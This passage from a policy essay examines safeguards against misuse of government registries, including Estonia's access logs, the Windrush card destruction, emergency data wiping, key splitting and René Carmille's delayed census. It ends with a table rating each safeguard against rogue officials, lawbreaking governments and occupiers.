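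Estonia's most serious recent dispute involved a database that the tracker did not cover. ERR News' *Newspaper editorials* reports that agencies could request people's bank data automatically through a register meant for debt enforcement, and that they made tens of thousands of requests in a year. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, whose office reviews whether the state acts lawfully, announced that agencies had viewed 2,000 bank statements without a legal basis, according to the European Ombudsman's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025). An inspection by Madise's office uncovered the practice, which account holders could not have complained about because nobody had told them of it.

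Pakosta then suspended access for the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, and for the tax board. Madise insisted that parliament, not the agencies, should decide which bank data they could see, according to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*. The suspension lasted more than a year and hindered the unit's work. Its head, Matis Mäeker, said that if criminals moved €700,000 from a Finnish association to an Estonian account, the unit could not tell Finland where the money had gone, as Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) reports. Parliament approved new rules in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026).

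That month the justice ministry also cut off the police and the Internal Security Service from the enforcement register because they had missed the 1 October deadline to connect to the tracker. The tax board and the bailiffs had met it (Daily Baltic, *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register*, 2026). The head of the security service replied that the law did not require it to use the tracker for security work or vetting, and asked for its access back for those purposes (Daily Baltic, *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register*, 2026).

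*When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that the November bill would let authorities temporarily withhold entries that could compromise a criminal case or national security. Some delay is reasonable, since a suspect who sees the entry could destroy evidence. But a government could use the same exception to hide searches for its opponents by calling them a security threat. It could also stop recording certain searches, or publish the log and ignore the complaints. Cryptographic seals can reveal changes to old entries, but not searches that were never recorded. An occupier would have even less to fear from a log, and could read it to find out whom the previous police had been watching.

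Inspectors also need agencies to keep the logs long enough to check. Estonia has no uniform period for keeping them, according to an official at its data protection authority (Keppi (2025), in *answer to request*). Agencies also sometimes miss their own mistakes. The Estonian police's own review missed a case in which an officer checking a gun licence obtained an ambulance crew's notes, and the data protection authority warned the police about it in November 2026 (Teige (2026), in *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records*).

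AI agents can also make access logs less useful. An agent looking for 50 people may read ten million records, and if the log then shows ten million residents the same routine entry, none of them learns anything from it. A useful log would have to record who gave the agent its task, what they asked for, and whose names it returned. Inspectors could then use AI to read every request instead of a small sample, which would help a watchdog like Madise's office considerably, as long as the government let it see the requests.

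### Deletion and emergency destruction

Deleting old records prevents anyone from misusing them later, if no copies remain, but it can also harm people who need them as evidence. In 2010, Britain's Home Office destroyed thousands of landing cards that recorded the arrival of Caribbean immigrants in the 1950s and 1960s. These immigrants, known as the Windrush generation after one of the first ships, had a right to stay, but many had never received a document that proved it. The Home Office later justified the destruction by citing the duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary.

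From 2012 the government made landlords, employers and others check people's immigration status more strictly. Some long-settled residents lost jobs, homes or medical treatment because they could not prove when they had arrived. A review of past cases found that officials had detained or removed at least 164 people who might have been in the country since before 1973.

Home Office staff told *The Guardian* in 2018 that they had used the cards to confirm dates of arrival. The government replied, correctly, that a card could not prove that someone had lived in Britain ever since. Officials often demanded several documents for each year of residence, so the cards alone would not have prevented the scandal. But they would have helped people who had no other proof of arrival, particularly those who came after 1960, when the passenger lists in the National Archives end. The Home Office could have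 avoided this loss by giving people proof of their status before it destroyed the cards.

Emergency destruction is meant to keep registry data from an invader. Two days before Russia's full-scale attack in February 2022, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official told Politico that the government was preparing to move sensitive data out of Kyiv and wipe its servers if Russian troops moved to seize the capital. Ukraine then copied important state data to servers abroad. Estonia keeps copies of critical databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. A foreign copy makes it easier to destroy the one at home, because the government can still pay pensions and prove who owns which house after the war.

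Destroying records can also harm people. When American diplomats left their embassy in Kabul in August 2021, they destroyed sensitive papers so that the Taliban could not use them. The papers included the passports of some Afghans who had applied for visas and now needed their passports to escape.

The hardest part of planning to destroy a registry in an emergency is deciding when to act. Konstad gave up Norway's refugee register on the day of the invasion, while Amsterdam's Jewish community turned down a similar offer. If only a minister can order the destruction, there may be no one to give the order once the minister has fled, but if any local official can, someone may do it by mistake or out of malice. A destruction plan also doesn't protect a minority from an elected government that turns on it, because that government controls the plan.

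AI cannot help anyone read a file that no longer exists, but it makes forgotten backups and old exports more valuable because software can piece them back together. A model trained on the records may also have memorised parts of them.

### Splitting a key between independent bodies

A government can encrypt a file and divide the key among several offices so that none can open the file alone. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a key. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

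Suppose the key is the number 1,234. A computer chooses a random slope, say 166, and calculates points on this line:

y = 1,234 + 166x

A registry can split the key to an encrypted file among three institutions so that any two of them can open it together. Suppose the key is 1,234. A computer picks a random slope, such as 166, and calculates points on the line y = 1,234 + 166x. It gives a court the point for x = 1, which is 1,400, the data protection authority the point for x = 2, which is 1,566, and parliament's auditor the point for x = 3, which is 1,732. The computer then deletes the key and the slope. If the court and the data protection authority agree to open the file, they subtract 1,400 from 1,566 to get the slope, then subtract the slope from 1,400 to get the key. Neither can work out the key alone, because a line through its single point could fit any key. Real systems use much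 larger numbers and work with remainders after division by a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing.

Any two of these three bodies can open the file, so it can still be opened if one loses its share. If the designers use a curve that takes three points to determine, all three bodies have to agree. This protects better against misuse, but one office could then lock the file for good by losing its share. Each body could also destroy its share in an emergency, which is much quicker than burning a building full of registry cards.

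The protection depends on the bodies being independent. If each has a 20% chance of giving in to an unlawful demand, whatever the others do, the chance that all three give in is 0.8%. The chance that at least two give in, which is enough under the two-out-of-three rule, is about 10%. If one party appoints the heads of all three and they act together, the chance is 20% under either rule. An occupier who arrests all three heads may get the key the same day.

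Keeping a share of the key in another country makes this harder. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that did something similar without splitting a key. It kept its answers in one file, names in another, and the "bridge" between them abroad, where domestic courts could not order anyone to hand it over. A government can still threaten the foreign holder's staff or relatives at home.

Splitting a decryption key into shares suits records that officials rarely need in full, such as old census forms or the table that connects separate identity numbers. It is less well suited to a population register, which officials use all day, because the system must keep decrypting the data and anyone who controls the system can copy the results. AI cannot work out a missing share, because the other share contains no information about it. But if the records describe people in detail, a model may be able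 to name them without the connecting table.

### René Carmille

All these arrangements depend on somebody refusing an abusive request. The most famous example is René Carmille, who ran France's wartime statistical service. Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, defends him as a saboteur who was secretly preparing an army to fight the Germans. From 1940 his staff put a file of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on punched cards. He organised a census of occupations in the unoccupied zone in July 1941 to get the soldiers' current addresses.

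Carmille also needed the justice ministry's cooperation to copy birth records, so, according to Lévy, he agreed to include a census question, number 11, asking whether people were "of Jewish race". He also promised Xavier Vallat, who ran the agency for Jewish affairs, that his machines would process the separate census of Jews. Lévy regards both offers as decoys. The only known use of question 11 was to excuse some young men from compulsory youth camps after they had declared themselves Jewish.

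Carmille's service received about 110,000 forms from the census of Jews, and he orally instructed his staff to delay the work. By the time the Gestapo arrested him in February 1944, his staff had produced only an unfinished statistical table without names. Significance puts the number of forms at 140,000 and adds that "some say" he sabotaged the machines so that they could not punch column 11, which would have identified Jews. The sabotage is much less well supported than the delay.

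Seltzer and Anderson instead fault Carmille for proposals that exposed vulnerable people to further danger, and some of Lévy's own evidence supports them. Carmille's office in Algiers tested codes that distinguished Jews and Muslims from other residents. After the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, his punched cards helped the French army there mobilise quickly, but along discriminatory lines. In France, his service also processed compulsory change-of-address reports, which covered about 4.4 million people in 1942.

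The two accounts are largely compatible. Carmille seems to have wanted a register for the army and to have kept the part about Jews from becoming useful. Lévy writes in the alumni magazine of the École Polytechnique, where Carmille studied, and is openly trying to restore Carmille's reputation, but nobody seriously disputes that Carmille's service failed to produce a list of Jews. Nobody knows how many people this saved. It could not protect those in the Paris police's card index, which the police used for the arrests of July 1942. Carmille also took a large risk with other people's safety, because a successor could have processed the forms properly.

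In December 1942, after the Germans occupied southern France, Carmille had the mobilisation files destroyed and the most compromising papers buried. He could do this because he controlled the files, and he could delay the census of Jews because slow work was normal. A language model that takes ten seconds per form and handles 1,000 forms at once would finish 110,000 in about 18 minutes, so a director could not credibly blame technical problems for a three-year delay.

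### Whether inefficiency protects people

Some supporters of unified state data argue that the delays and gaps in government files were never a good safeguard. An essay in City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the American government's use of Palantir on these grounds. It calls leaving data unused in a vault a "passive model of privacy" and proposes connecting the databases under strict privacy rules. The expected gains include simpler taxes, faster decisions on benefits and less fraud. Its model is Estonia, which combined its data gradually and openly.

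Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* that agencies often kept data separate on purpose, to stop other parts of government from using it to punish or harass people.

Some historical evidence supports the City Journal essay. South Africa's pass bureau was very inefficient, but the police still arrested people for not carrying a pass book. Missing papers harmed the Windrush generation. Inefficiency tends to hurt people who need something from the state more than it hurts a police force with time and money. AI strengthens the argument because it can clear backlogs even if nobody has decided to connect the files.

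Deliberately separating registries is different from running them inefficiently. A health service with its own identity numbers, its own administrators and a legal duty to refuse police requests for data may work very well. Better software clears backlogs without removing that legal duty.

The proposal also depends on the controls being introduced at the same time as the connections. The essay concedes that the United States is not "a well-functioning republic" and that privacy legislation has stalled in Washington. Even in Estonia, the tracker covers fewer than a tenth of the databases that the government wants to include, nine years after it appeared. Strict controls are also much easier to remove than connections. A new government can switch off a log or dismiss an inspector in a day, and it will still have the connected files. A government that wants the benefits could connect only the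 files that a particular service needs, and let courts or inspectors cut the connection if the rules are broken.

### Three kinds of threat

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and assume that AI has made searching easy. A rogue official breaks the rules of a state that otherwise follows them. An elected government that overrides the law controls the agencies but may still face courts and elections, while an occupier faces neither.

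| Safeguard | Rogue official | Elected government that overrides the law | Occupier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group field | Strong | Moderate, since it can infer the entry or order a new registration | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Samples and deliberate errors | Strong, for statistics only | Moderate, for statistics only | Moderate, for statistics only |
| Separate files and numbers | Moderate | Weak once it can order agencies to connect | Weak, since it can demand a list from each office |
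| Confidentiality laws | Moderate | Moderate while courts are independent | None |
| Professional codes | Weak | Weak, but may encourage resistance | Weak |
| Logs that citizens can read | Strong if inspectors also check them | Weak, since it can hide entries | None, and the log may help it |
| Routine deletion | Strong if no copies remain | Strong for past records, but it can stop deleting | Strong for records already deleted |
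| Emergency destruction | None | Weak, since it controls the plan | Strong if someone acts in time |
| Split key | Strong for rarely used files | Moderate if the bodies are independent | Weak unless a share is abroad or its holder destroys it |
| Refusal by officials | Moderate, since colleagues can report the misuse | Uncertain, and weaker as AI replaces staff | Rare, but sometimes decisive |
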